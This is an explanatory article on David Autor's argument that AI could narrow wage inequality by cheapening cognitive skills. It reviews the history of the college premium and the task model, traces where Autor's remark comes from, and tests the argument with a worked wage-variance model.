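# David Autor's argument that automating cognitive skills could narrow wage inequality

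## What is a skill premium, and how did computers raise it?

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has suggested that artificial intelligence could make pay more equal. In his view, physical skills and the ability to care for or reassure other people vary only moderately from person to person, while knowledge and reasoning vary a great deal and are highly paid in modern economies. If machines supplied them cheaply, the trait that most separates high earners from low earners would lose some of its value. This would be a reversal, because over some forty years computers helped to widen pay gaps in the United States and elsewhere. Autor did much of the research that explains how, and he uses most of the same terms in his newer argument.

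### Pay, capability and scarcity

A worker's wage depends on what the worker can produce. Autor (2014), in *Skills, education, and the rise of earnings inequality*, splits this into capability, the tasks a person can do, and scarcity, how few people can do them relative to employers' need for them. A hospital needs both cleaners and anaesthetists, but it pays cleaners far less because most adults could learn to clean a ward fairly quickly, while very few could learn to anaesthetise a patient safely.

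A *skill premium* is the extra pay that goes with having more of a skill, or a qualification that indicates it. Economists most often use the *college premium*, the percentage by which the average pay of college graduates exceeds that of people who stopped at high school. To measure the overall spread of pay, they often use the *90/10 ratio*, which is the wage of a worker at the 90th percentile, who earns more than 90% of workers, divided by the wage of a worker at the 10th percentile.

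In an imaginary town, high-school graduates average $20 an hour and college graduates average $30, so the college premium is 50 per cent. When all the town's workers are ranked from lowest to highest pay, the one a tenth of the way up earns $15 and the one nine tenths of the way up earns $52.50, so the 90/10 ratio is 3.5. If the college graduates' average rises to $40 and the 90th-percentile wage rises to $70, while the other wages stay the same, the premium doubles to 100 per cent and the ratio rises to about 4.7. The United States went through nearly the same change between 1980 and 2017.

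A degree is only a rough measure of skill, and employers might be paying for the certificate itself. Autor's evidence that they also pay for ability comes from a test of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gave to adults in 22 countries between 2011 and 2013. Full-time workers whose numeracy scores were one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores five people in six) earned 18 per cent more on average. They earned 28 per cent more in the United States, the largest gap in any of the countries, and less than 13 per cent more in Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic. The comparison controls only for sex and work experience, so part of the American premium may come from things that tend to accompany numeracy, such as well-connected parents. The differences between countries are harder to dismiss,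 and since Swedish and American firms can buy the same computers, technology alone cannot determine how much employers pay for cognitive skills.

### The race between education and technology

In an essay excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Autor recounts a puzzle that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen considered in 1974. The number of Dutch workers with education beyond high school had grown enormously for decades, which would normally lower their wages, yet their wages had kept rising. Tinbergen's answer was that new technology kept increasing the demand for educated workers while schools and universities kept increasing the supply. The skill premium rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster.

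For much of the twentieth century, American education kept up with the demand for skilled workers. In 1900, by Autor's account, four in ten US jobs were in agriculture and a typical young American left school after six to eight grades. Mass high schooling followed, and after the Second World War mass college attendance. The share of all working hours supplied by college graduates grew by 0.87 percentage points a year until 1982, but then slowed to 0.47 points a year. One cause was the end of the Vietnam War. Young men had been able to put off military service by enrolling in college, and many stopped enrolling when the draft ended. Demand for graduates did not slow. The average graduate earned 48 per cent more per week than the average high-school graduate in 1981, 72 per cent more in 1990, 90 per cent in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2005.

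The race has a simple mathematical form. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, treat the economy as using two kinds of labour, college and high-school, which employers can partly swap for each other. If each group earns what its last hour of work adds to output, then

growth of the college premium = (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) ÷ σ

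where σ (sigma) measures how easily employers swap one group for the other. The easier the swap, the less a shortage of graduates raises their pay. From US data for 1914 to 2017 the three economists estimate σ at about 1.62, which means that a 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative pay by around 6 per cent. Their figures, in approximate per cent per year, run as follows.

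| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Relative demand for graduates | Graduates' relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

For 1979 to 1999, the calculation is (4.21 − 2.28) ÷ 1.62, or 1.19 per cent a year. Compounded over two decades, that raises skilled workers' wages by about 27 per cent relative to those of less skilled workers.

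Autor and colleagues inferred the demand column from supply and pay, so it also reflects anything else that changed graduates' relative wages, including weaker unions and a minimum wage that lost value to inflation. They still give technology the main role, because employers within the same industries and firms kept shifting towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which weaker unions would not explain. Growth in demand for graduates slowed from the early 1990s, just when computers were spreading fastest, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a puzzle.

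On their measure, the college premium rose from about 49 per cent in 1979 to about 96 per cent in 2017, and the 90/10 ratio for hourly wages rose from about 3.5 in 1980 to 4.2 in 2000 and 4.7 in 2017. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, extends the series and finds that the premium rose from 1980 to about 2015 and has been flat since. Overall wage inequality has narrowed modestly since about 2015. Camner McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports San Francisco Fed research that uses a different measure, on which the premium doubled from 39 per cent in 1980 to 79 per cent in 2000 and then hardly moved. The researchers disagree about when the rise ended, but all place most of it before 2000.

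The college premium also explains less of the growth in American wage inequality than it used to. Katz calculates that rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of the growth between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Most of the later growth was in inequality among graduates. Part of that came from postgraduate degrees, as a year of postgraduate study was associated with about 7 per cent higher pay in 1980 and about 19 per cent in 2017. A technology that closed the pay gap between graduates and everyone else would therefore leave a good deal of wage inequality in place.

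### Routine and non-routine tasks

The race model assumes that technology raises the demand for graduates but doesn't explain why. It also fits poorly with the fact that pay for Americans without degrees fell rather than just lagging behind, which Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* highlights from Autor's essay. To explain both the rising demand and the falling pay, economists had to look at what computers do.

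*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used what economists now call the *task model*, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine might do. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. By these definitions, a computer could do a bookkeeper's tasks without having the bookkeeper's skills.

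In this vocabulary, a task is *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Some routine tasks are manual, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line, and some are cognitive, such as keeping accounts or connecting telephone calls. A task is *non-routine* if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Persuading a client and steering a car through city traffic are both non-routine. Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how hard people find it. In 2003 programmers could write the rules for bookkeeping, which takes training, but not for reading a scrawled cheque, which nearly any adult can do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, and it limited what ordinary software could take over.

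The real cost of computing power fell by a factor of more than a trillion over the twentieth century, and employers began to hand routine tasks to machines. Earlier office technology had created work for large numbers of clerks, but computers were the first office technology that could do the clerks' work. In Autor, Levy and Murnane's model, a computer is a perfect substitute for a person in routine tasks, so employers will pay a person no more for those tasks than a computer costs. The wage for routine work therefore falls in step with the price of computing.

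Professionals gained from the same price fall. A lawyer's argument rests on searches through past cases and a manager's decision rests on market figures. When searching and calculating become cheap, the lawyer and the manager get more of both, and each hour of their own judgement produces more. The model expresses this in one equation:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

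Here β is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. If β is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, a 10 per cent fall in the price of computing cuts the routine wage by 10 per cent and raises the non-routine wage by about 11 per cent.

In the equation, displaced workers move into non-routine work that computers make more valuable, but few typists or machinists could become lawyers. Many went instead into food service, cleaning, security and home healthcare. These jobs are also non-routine, since they require dexterity, eyesight and common sense, and computers changed them little. They pay badly because a large share of adults can do them with modest training. The newcomers added to the supply of labour, which, as Equitable Growth notes, held down wages at the bottom in occupations that machines had not automated. Economists use the term *job polarisation* for the combined result,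 in which employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations and shrinks in the middle.

New kinds of work could have replaced the lost middle-wage jobs, as they had in earlier decades. According to the essay excerpted on Conversable Economist, most new work for people without degrees between 1940 and 1980 appeared in construction, transport, factories, offices and sales. After 1980 it appeared mainly in low-paid personal services, while new work for graduates was concentrated in the professions and management.

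The evidence for the task model is good, though uneven. Autor and colleagues matched the US Labor Department's descriptions of more than 12,000 occupations to census and survey data, and scored the workforce on each type of task on a scale where the 1960 average is 50. Between 1970 and 1998, interactive work such as managing and negotiating rose by 11.5 points and analytical work by 6.8, while routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 and routine manual work by 4.3. The timing fits the model, because both kinds of routine work were still growing in the 1960s. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 also took up computers faster, although that reliance explains only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The model explains some 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards graduates from 1970 to 1998. The job descriptions covered service occupations thinly, so they are less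 reliable for the bottom of the labour market. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Autor cites in his essay, later estimated that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the growth in pay gaps between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016, and for all of the fall in real wages among men who had not finished high school.

### Machines that learn from examples

By the early 2000s, economists had good reason to expect the next technology to widen pay gaps again. Electrification, mass production and telecommunications had each shifted work from physical to mental tasks, and computers had taken over the simpler mental tasks and made the rest more valuable. Governments therefore pushed for more schooling. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) recalls Bill Clinton's slogan from the 1990s, "what you earn depends on what you learn."

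But the expectation rested on a limitation of ordinary software, which can do only what someone has managed to spell out, and machine learning removes that limitation. In the slides for his 2025 talk, Katz explains that a learning system infers its instructions from many examples, so it can write emails, analyse data or prepare presentations even though nobody has written down the rules for doing these things well. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor compared traditional computing to an orchestral player reading the notes and AI to a jazz musician who can improvise.

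In 2003 Autor and colleagues wrote that flexible, creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and mentioned neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, only in a footnote. Graduates had an advantage in those tasks. Computers raised the pay of lawyers and managers because the machines could search and calculate for them but could not exercise judgment. A machine that can also exercise judgment might still make a lawyer more productive, but an employer could equally use it to replace the lawyer, as employers once used computers to replace clerks, or give it to someone with much less training to do the same work.

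## What does Autor claim?

If employers used AI to replace lawyers, or to let people with less training do legal work, people would earn less for legal knowledge than they do now. Autor reportedly applied this reasoning to the whole labour market. He reportedly said that cognitive skills vary widely between people, while physical and emotional skills roughly follow a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve in which most people are near the average and few are at the extremes.

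### A remark without a confirmed source

The remark has no confirmed first-hand source. Autor does not make it in either of his two appearances for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in March 2023. One was a conversation with the economist Anton Korinek, published as Korinek's *Exploring the impact of language models on cognitive automation*. The other was a panel on 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, which appeared as Brookings' *ChatGPT and the Future of Work* (2023). Nor does he make it in three other conversations and talks:

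- a January 2021 webinar, GovAI's *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, held by an AI governance centre then based in Oxford;
- an August 2023 talk to OpenAI's public forum, *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future* (Autor, 2025);
- a January 2026 podcast, Thoman's *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*.

It is also missing from the free part of his interview with Mounk.

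Autor may have made this claim on another podcast, *What's Your Problem?*. MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which he co-directs, lists his episode as "How AI Could Reduce Inequality" and dates it 9 July 2026. According to the summary from Pushkin, the podcast's producer, he explains how computers widened the gap between graduates and other workers, and why AI might open expert fields to more people. He reaches a similar conclusion there, but by talking about expertise. His exact words about the distribution of skills, and the question that prompted them, are unknown.

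Some of the closest statements in the transcripts come from other speakers. Korinek set up his conversation as a panel, with the language models ChatGPT and Claude as the other guests. Autor asked Claude what would happen to the distribution of income if AI surpassed people at most work. Claude generated text suggesting that human labour might shift towards creative and interpersonal activities, and later that caring for others could grow in value. Korinek had instructed the model to argue the case for cognitive automation, so these lines are not evidence of Autor's views. At the OpenAI talk, an audience member proposed that steam engines had removed human energy from production and that AI might now remove the cognitive part. Autor agreed that this complemented his account, then turned to how factories had reorganised work.

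### The argument in steps

The numbered version below is therefore a reconstruction, which sets out the reasoning behind the reported remark.

1. Employers pay for several kinds of skill: physical, emotional and cognitive.
2. Physical and emotional skills vary modestly from person to person.
3. Cognitive skills vary greatly.
4. Employers today pay heavily for cognitive skills.
5. AI will make the knowledge part of work cheap.
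6. Therefore, differences in pay will shrink.

Suppose a care assistant and a financial analyst each earn $12 an hour for the physical and emotional side of their work. Knowledge adds $3 for the care assistant and $33 for the analyst, so they earn $15 and $45, a ratio of three to one. If AI cuts the price of knowledge by two thirds, they earn $13 and $23, and the ratio falls to about 1.8, although neither worker's ability has changed. Both earn less than before. The example also assumes that pay is a simple sum of separate parts, which is among the things a test of the logic has to examine.

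Autor's claims about how skills vary and what employers pay for describe the present, so data on skills and wages can test them. The fall in the price of knowledge and the narrowing of pay gaps are forecasts, and pay gaps may not narrow even if knowledge becomes cheaper. AI has already spread widely, however. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), Autor says that at least half of workers use AI in their jobs, many without their employer knowing.

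### What he has said and what he has only implied

Autor says that employers pay for skill according to its scarcity. Autor (2022), like his earlier work, starts from capability and scarcity. In the OpenAI talk, he compared crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, and crossing guards protect children's lives, but controllers earn about four times as much. Almost every US state lets people work as crossing guards without training, while controllers must attend a specialised college and serve an apprenticeship. Controllers have what Autor calls *expertise*, meaning the knowledge or competence needed for a particular goal. It earns a premium only if the goal has market value and most people lack the expertise.

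Autor attributed the low pay of service work to the number of people who can do it, both on the Brookings panel and in a WBUR radio interview, *How artificial intelligence can help American workers* (2024). This comes close to saying that physical and emotional skills vary little. His most direct comment on emotional skills came in the GovAI webinar, when Korinek asked what sort of education he would recommend. "You can't make a living just being empathetic," he answered, and added that nobody can make a living just by adding up columns of numbers either. Neither skill is scarce, since so many people have empathy and machines can do arithmetic.

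But a skill can be common and still vary a great deal. Most adults can learn to drive a taxi, yet they would differ enormously in how well they drove a racing car. Taxi drivers earn little because so many people can drive well enough, so their pay is almost no guide to how good the best drivers are. Autor's comments on service work concern how many people are good enough for the job, whereas the remark about distributions concerns the whole range from worst to best. The phrase "normal distribution" doesn't specify how wide that range is, because a bell curve can be narrow or wide.

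Autor also implies, more than states, that cognitive skills vary widely. He says that expertise is scarce, but much of that scarcity comes from training, and air traffic controllers would be less rare if more people went to air traffic control college. In the webinar he was wary of assuming that most people are close to the limit of what they can learn. He recalled that when American high schools expanded, around the start of the twentieth century, sceptics doubted that ordinary children could manage the work. Wide differences in what people know today could therefore reflect training as well as ability.

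Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) make an argument closer to the remark in *Equalizer or amplifier*. Machines have sometimes made differences in physical strength matter less by substituting for human effort, as when a forklift lets a weak worker move as much as a strong one. At other times, machines have amplified those differences. They think AI could do either to differences in cognitive ability. They also cite evidence that computers increased inequality by education but reduced it by cognitive ability. If that is right, it is a mistake to treat education and cognitive ability as the same thing, which the phrase "cognitive skills" makes it easy to do.

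Autor's recorded view of what AI can supply is narrower than the reconstruction. In the OpenAI talk, he divided professional work into formal knowledge and the ability to apply it to a particular case, which he calls *translational* expertise. A lawyer, for example, applies what she learned for the bar exam to a client's problem. He thinks AI can supply some of the formal knowledge that takes people years to acquire, while people continue to do much of the translating. He said that if a patient arrived at a clinic and found him in place of the nurse, with no medical training but an AI to tell him what to do, the patient would run away. On this view, the ability to apply knowledge stays scarce even after AI makes the knowledge widely available, and people may differ in that ability as much as they did in knowledge.

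Physical skill may also lose value. On the Brookings panel, Autor asked whether machines would end up doing all the thinking while people handled the physical tasks. He then noted that much of the difficulty in robotics lies in the calculation around a movement rather than in the movement itself. Automating cognition could therefore produce capable robots, and workers would lose part of the advantage that physical skill gives them in his argument. He was more reassuring in the interview with Mounk, where he said that hands-on work would need people for decades even if robotics made great progress.

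### Cheaper experts, or more people doing expert work

The reconstruction also differs from Autor's recorded views on whether a fall in the value of expertise would be welcome. It has pay gaps narrowing because knowledge loses value, which Autor usually describes as harm. At Brookings, he gave the example of the London taxi driver who had memorised the city's streets. Satellite navigation helped passengers but made the driver's scarce skill common. A change like that can narrow the pay gap between experts and other workers without raising anyone's pay.

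He hopes instead that AI will let more people do expert work, and he developed a version of this argument in a 2024 essay on middle-class jobs. He told Thoman that people with sound basic training and good tools could do some of the work in medicine, law and software that only professionals do now. Professionals would face more competition, which he does not think would be bad, given how much everyone else pays for their services. The pay gap would narrow here too, but partly because people in the middle would earn more.

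The tools Autor has in mind work only for people who already have some skill. He told Korinek that a cookbook is useless to him because he is a terrible cook, but that it can help a fairly good cook improve. At OpenAI, he said he would electrocute himself or start a fire if he tried to replace his fuse box by following a YouTube video, but that the same video could help someone who already knew a little electrical work. AI of this kind could help partly trained workers a great deal and untrained workers very little. That might narrow the wage gap between middle and high earners while widening the one between middle and low earners.

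On the Brookings panel, Autor reduced the uncertainty to two questions. One was whether the workers AI made more effective would be those already at the top of their field or those in the middle with reasonable skills. He mentioned an experiment by his students Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT improved the work of weaker writers, and said that it "brings the bottom up". GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* names him among the leading economists who have praised such findings. He did not think the pattern was universal, since ChatGPT would not help someone who could not read, and he took up the question again in a 2026 study of patent lawyers.

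His other question was how much more of a service customers would buy as it became cheaper, which economists call the *elasticity of demand*. If AI lets translators work 50 per cent faster and customers then order 50 per cent more translation, there is as much work for translators as before. If customers order hardly any more, translators compete for the limited work and the price collapses. Autor described the result as "dirt cheap or water cheap". In that case, even an AI that helped the weakest workers most could leave the whole occupation badly paid.

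### Possibility or prediction?

Autor says AI could bring about greater equality, but he doesn't say in any of these conversations that he expects it to. In the 2021 webinar, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, he said almost the reverse of his later remark. He thought 3D printing would reduce the number of people who make things and increase the number who design them. Like many of the technologies his MIT task force had studied, he said, it would slowly devalue physical skills and make cognitive skills more important.

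In his 2022 paper, Autor declined to forecast what AI would do to work, and in March 2023 he told the Brookings audience that he was much less confident in any prediction than he had been a couple of years earlier. He explained to Korinek that, because machines could now learn from examples, he could no longer say "very confidently what we can't use these tools for". He also did not claim to know whose work AI would complement and whose it would replace, especially once prices across the economy had adjusted.

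By August 2023 he was describing the hopeful outcome in more detail, though with no more certainty. He said AI might make human skills more valuable or might devalue expertise and displace workers, and he called both outcomes "completely feasible". When an audience member asked whether he was still optimistic about rebuilding the middle class, he replied that this was a "design goal" that would not come about by itself. He proposed that developers use a rough test of whether a tool lets someone with less formal training do more valuable work, and compared this to measuring carbon dioxide when trying to slow global warming. He had also suggested to Korinek that governments fund such tools through programmes like DARPA, the US military research agency.

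He was no more confident in 2026. In January he told Thoman that people who worry about the number of jobs are worrying about the wrong thing. He fears that work will be plentiful but wages lower once expertise has become a commodity, and he recommended being "optimistic and pessimistic simultaneously". He told Mounk that economists do not yet have a very good answer to the question of which human skills AI will make more valuable. He also warned that even if pay gaps narrow, workers as a group could lose out to the owners of machines. By his figures, workers' share of US national income has already fallen by about eight percentage points, from above 60 per cent. He thought it unlikely that labour would lose its value altogether, but said that a further fall of 20 points would be "pretty seismic".

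## When does cheaper cognition narrow pay?

The care assistant on $15 an hour and the analyst on $45 are only two workers, and a real labour force contains many mixtures of skills. Checking the argument for all of them requires a rule that turns skills into pay and a way to add up the differences in pay. The model below is about the simplest that does both. It is an illustration, not Autor's own model of AI, although *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) used a wage equation of much the same form to study how employers reward different tasks.

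### A wage equation with three skills

log wage = a + bC·C + bS·S + bP·P

C, S and P are a worker's cognitive, emotional and physical skills, on scales where the average worker scores zero. The constant a sets the average worker's pay, say at $20 an hour. Each b is the market price of a skill. The log is the natural logarithm, which turns equal percentage differences in pay into equal steps. A price of 0.5 therefore means one more unit of a skill multiplies pay by about 1.65, whatever the worker would otherwise earn.

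Skills multiply pay here, whereas in the example of the care assistant and the analyst, each skill added a separate sum of dollars. In that example, cutting the price of knowledge by two thirds lowered the ratio of their wages from 3 to about 1.8. If knowledge instead multiplies pay and accounts for the whole gap between them, the same cut lowers the ratio to the cube root of 3, or about 1.4. Pay becomes more equal under either assumption, but how much more equal depends a good deal on which is right.

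The usual measure of spread in such a model is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, written σ. Suppose first that the three skills are independent, so that knowing how well someone reasons gives no clue to how well they comfort a patient. The variances of independent quantities add up, and multiplying a quantity by b multiplies its variance by b². So

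variance of log wages = bC²σC² + bS²σS² + bP²σP²

Now let cognitive skill have a standard deviation of 1, let emotional and physical skill each have one of 0.3, and set every price at 0.5. These numbers are invented to match the shape of Autor's reported remark. They give

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.295

If each skill follows a bell curve, so do log wages. The 90th percentile then lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and the 10th lies 1.28 below, so the 90/10 ratio is e raised to the power 2.56 × √0.295, or about 4.0. The worker at the 10th percentile earns $10 an hour and the worker at the 90th earns $40. The total variance of 0.295 is plausible, since Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, put the variance of log hourly wages among American men aged 25 to 61 at 0.30 around 1980 and 0.49 around 2010. The example's division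 between skills, which attributes 85 per cent of the variance to cognition, is less certain.

If AI then cuts bC from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the cognitive term shrinks from 0.25 to 0.01, the total variance falls to 0.055 and the 90/10 ratio drops to about 1.8. The workers at the 10th and 90th percentiles now earn about $15 and $27. Most of the effect comes from the early cuts, because the variance depends on the square of bC. Cutting bC from 0.5 to 0.4 removes 0.09 from the variance, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 0.03.

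Pay gaps narrow within occupations as well as between them. Fortin and Lemieux (2016) make this point in *Inequality and Changes in Task Prices* about any wage equation that multiplies skills by their prices. If legal reasoning loses value, the pay gap between lawyers and cleaners shrinks, and so does the gap between good and mediocre lawyers.

Employers might respond to cheap cognition by paying more for emotional skill. In the example, the price of emotional skill, bS, would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.7 to restore the original variance of 0.295. A worker one standard deviation above average in emotional skill would then earn about two thirds more than an average one, compared with 16 per cent more at the start. The price has to more than triple because people differ so little in the skill. If the standard deviation of emotional skill were 0.6 instead of 0.3, slightly less than a doubling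 of its price would undo the whole effect of cheaper cognition. Wage data can be used to check whether employers are in fact paying more for emotional skill.

Even if inequality returned to its old level, the same people would not be at the top. If skills were independent, the correlation between a worker's old and new log wage would be only about 0.5, where 1 would mean everyone kept their relative position.

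### Why spread matters more than shape

The variance of log wages depends only on the spreads and prices of skills, not the shapes of their distributions. If every level of cognitive skill between −1.73 and 1.73 were equally common, its standard deviation would still be 1 and the variance of log wages would still be 0.295, though the 90/10 ratio would be about 4.3 instead of 4.0. If cognitive skill stayed normally distributed but had a standard deviation of 0.3, like the other skills, the ratio would be about 1.9. The argument therefore depends on cognitive skill being more widely spread than the others, and it would still work if all three skills were normally distributed.

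Pay can be lopsided even when skills are not. In the example, every skill follows a symmetric bell curve, yet the worker at the 90th percentile earns $20 more than the median worker, while the worker at the 10th earns only $10 less. The average wage is about $23, above the median of $20, because a few high earners pull it up. Neal and Rosen (1998), in *Theories of the Distribution of Labor Earnings*, list a long upper tail and an average above the median among the regular features of real earnings. A multiplicative wage equation produces both features from ordinary bell curves, so very high salaries are weak evidence that knowledge has an unusual distribution.

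A harder problem is that reasoning and kindness have no obvious common unit in which to compare their spreads. If a researcher rescales the measure of emotional skill so that its standard deviation doubles, the price per unit halves and the variance of pay stays the same. The formula uses only the product of price and spread, which is the extra pay that goes with being one standard deviation better at a skill. In the example, that product is 0.5 for cognition and 0.15 for each of the other two skills. So for wage inequality, the claims that cognitive skills vary greatly and that employers pay heavily for them amount to a single claim about this product. Separating them requires an independent measure of skill, such as how much work people get done.

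The spread of skill can also change over time, which can offset a change in price. If the price of cognitive skill, bC, fell by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, while the standard deviation of that skill rose from 1 to 1.3, the variance of log wages would still rise, to about 0.315.

Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*, studied pay gaps among men with the same education, experience and race. Economists had often read the growth of those gaps as a sign that employers were paying more for unmeasured ability. Lochner and his co-authors followed individual men for up to 20 years to see how well an early pay gap predicted a later one. If ability lasts and its price is steady, men who are ahead in one year should still be ahead long afterwards. In the late 1980s and 1990s, the later gaps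 predicted by early ones shrank sharply, so the researchers conclude that the price of unmeasured skill fell substantially. Pay gaps still widened, because differences in skill grew.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that, among older workers, those who start with more skill do not systematically gain or lose more of it later. Lochner and colleagues checked this assumption against repeated cognitive tests of older men, and it held up. Their "unobserved skill" is whatever education and experience don't explain, so it is not the same as cognitive skill. The finding still weakens any simple inference from a lower price of skill to more equal pay. If some workers learned a lot by using AI while others let their abilities lapse, differences in cognitive skill could grow as its price fell.

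### When skills go together

People who reason well may also tend to be good with other people, or they may tend to be worse. If skills are related, the variance formula gains three more terms:

variance of log wages = bC²σC² + bS²σS² + bP²σP² + 2bCbS·cov(C,S) + 2bCbP·cov(C,P) + 2bSbP·cov(S,P)

The covariance of two skills is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. It is positive when people who have more of one skill tend to have more of the other. If the correlation between cognitive and emotional skill is 0.5, cov(C,S) is 0.5 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.15, and the extra term adds 0.075 to the variance at the original prices. The table keeps physical skill independent and varies only the correlation between cognitive and emotional skill.

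| Correlation of cognitive and emotional skill | Variance when bC = 0.5 | 90/10 ratio | Variance when bC = 0.1 | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.220 | 3.3 | 0.040 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0.295 | 4.0 | 0.055 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.370 | 4.8 | 0.070 | 2.0 |

Pay is more unequal to begin with when the two skills are positively correlated, because people who earn more for one tend to earn more for the other. Cheaper cognition then reduces the variance by 0.30, compared with 0.24 when the skills are independent and 0.18 when they are negatively correlated. But the proportional reduction is a little over 80 per cent in every row.

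A negative correlation between cognitive and emotional skill also limits how far cheaper cognition can narrow pay. When people who lack emotional skill tend to have cognitive skill, pay for cognition partly compensates them. In the top row, inequality is lowest when bC is 0.075. If the price of cognition fell from there to zero, the variance would rise from just under 0.040 to 0.045. The increase is small in this example, but it would be larger if cognition had a strong negative correlation with something that employers paid for heavily.

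The correlation between cognitive and emotional skill matters more for who earns the most. If that correlation were 0.5, and pay for emotional skill rose enough to restore the old level of inequality, workers' old and new log wages would have a correlation of about 0.8. Mostly the same people would earn high wages, but more because of their emotional skill than before.

Erosa and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how closely abilities go together. They used wages and job choices to infer how productive American men would be in each of nine groups of occupations, and how strongly productivity in one group was correlated with productivity in another. All but two of the 36 correlations were positive, but only five exceeded 0.5 and nearly half lay between 0 and 0.2. Most jobs call on several skills at once, so these figures don't directly measure the correlation between reasoning and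 empathy. But they suggest that the bottom two rows of the table are more realistic than the top one.

### Cheap cognitive work and the reward for cognitive skill

The calculations so far assume that bC falls. If AI instead raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, the variance would rise to 0.405 and the 90/10 ratio to about 5.1. The model does not predict which will happen. The phrase "cheaper cognition" obscures this uncertainty, because cognitive work can become cheap for customers while cognitive skill becomes more valuable to the people who have it.

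In Fortin and Lemieux's model, a worker's pay depends on the price of a piece of work times the amount of it the worker's skill produces. They observe that advances in computing probably let professionals do more with the same skills, and that researchers cannot distinguish this from a rise in the price of the work using wage data alone. Suppose AI halves the price of a legal memo but lets each unit of a lawyer's skill produce three times as many memos. Each unit of skill then earns the lawyer 50% more. For pay to become more equal, AI has to help weak lawyers more than strong ones, or do the work without lawyers.

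Economists also use "price" for something slightly different from b. In many models, a fall in the price of a skill lowers the pay of everyone in an occupation by the same percentage. If all analysts' pay fell by a quarter, analysts would earn less relative to care workers, but the best analyst would still earn the same multiple of the worst analyst's wage. A fall in b instead reduces the percentage by which better analysts out-earn worse ones. This would happen if, for example, an AI tool brought the worst analyst's work nearly up to the standard of the best.

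The difference is large in past data. Erosa and colleagues estimated the across-the-board price changes that best matched shifts in jobs and average wages between nine groups of occupations from about 1980 to 2010. On their own, those price changes accounted for 0.004 of the 0.19 rise in the variance of log wages. Nearly all the growth in inequality came from wider differences in productivity within occupations, which could reflect either a greater spread of skill or a greater reward for it. The largest price change was only about 15 per cent, and AI could bring much bigger ones. Still, if the pattern holds, AI might do little to equalise pay by making all expert services somewhat cheaper, but could do a great deal by reducing the differences between experts.

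### Letting workers choose their jobs

In the wage equation everyone is paid for all three skills, as if the whole country worked in one occupation. Real workers can avoid jobs that need skills they are bad at. The standard way to analyse this comes from a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy, who imagined a population in which everybody must either hunt or fish. Each person has some ability at both and picks whichever pays more. As Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, this overturned economists' assumption that the difference between hunters' and fishermen's average earnings showed what a fisherman would gain by taking up hunting. The difference is a poor guide to that gain because the people who hunt are disproportionately those who are good at it.

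To fit the worked example into Roy's framework, suppose there are two occupations, analysis and care, ignoring physical skill. Analysis pays only for cognitive skill and care pays only for emotional skill, with the same spreads and prices as before. An average worker would earn $20 in either. If workers were assigned to jobs at random, the 90/10 ratio would be about 2.3. If they choose, half go into each occupation and the ratio is about 2.1. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, prove that whenever the logarithms of skills are normally distributed, free choice of occupation makes earnings more equal than random assignment would. The shape of the distribution matters here, because few of the model's implications hold if skills can follow any distribution at all.

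If bC again falls to 0.1, the 90/10 ratio with free choice drops from 2.1 to 1.3. Pay still becomes more equal, but the gain is distributed very differently.

| | 10th percentile, before | 10th percentile, after | 90th percentile, before | 90th percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is paid for all three skills | $10 | $15 | $40 | $27 |
| Workers choose between analysis and care | $18 | $19 | $38 | $25 |

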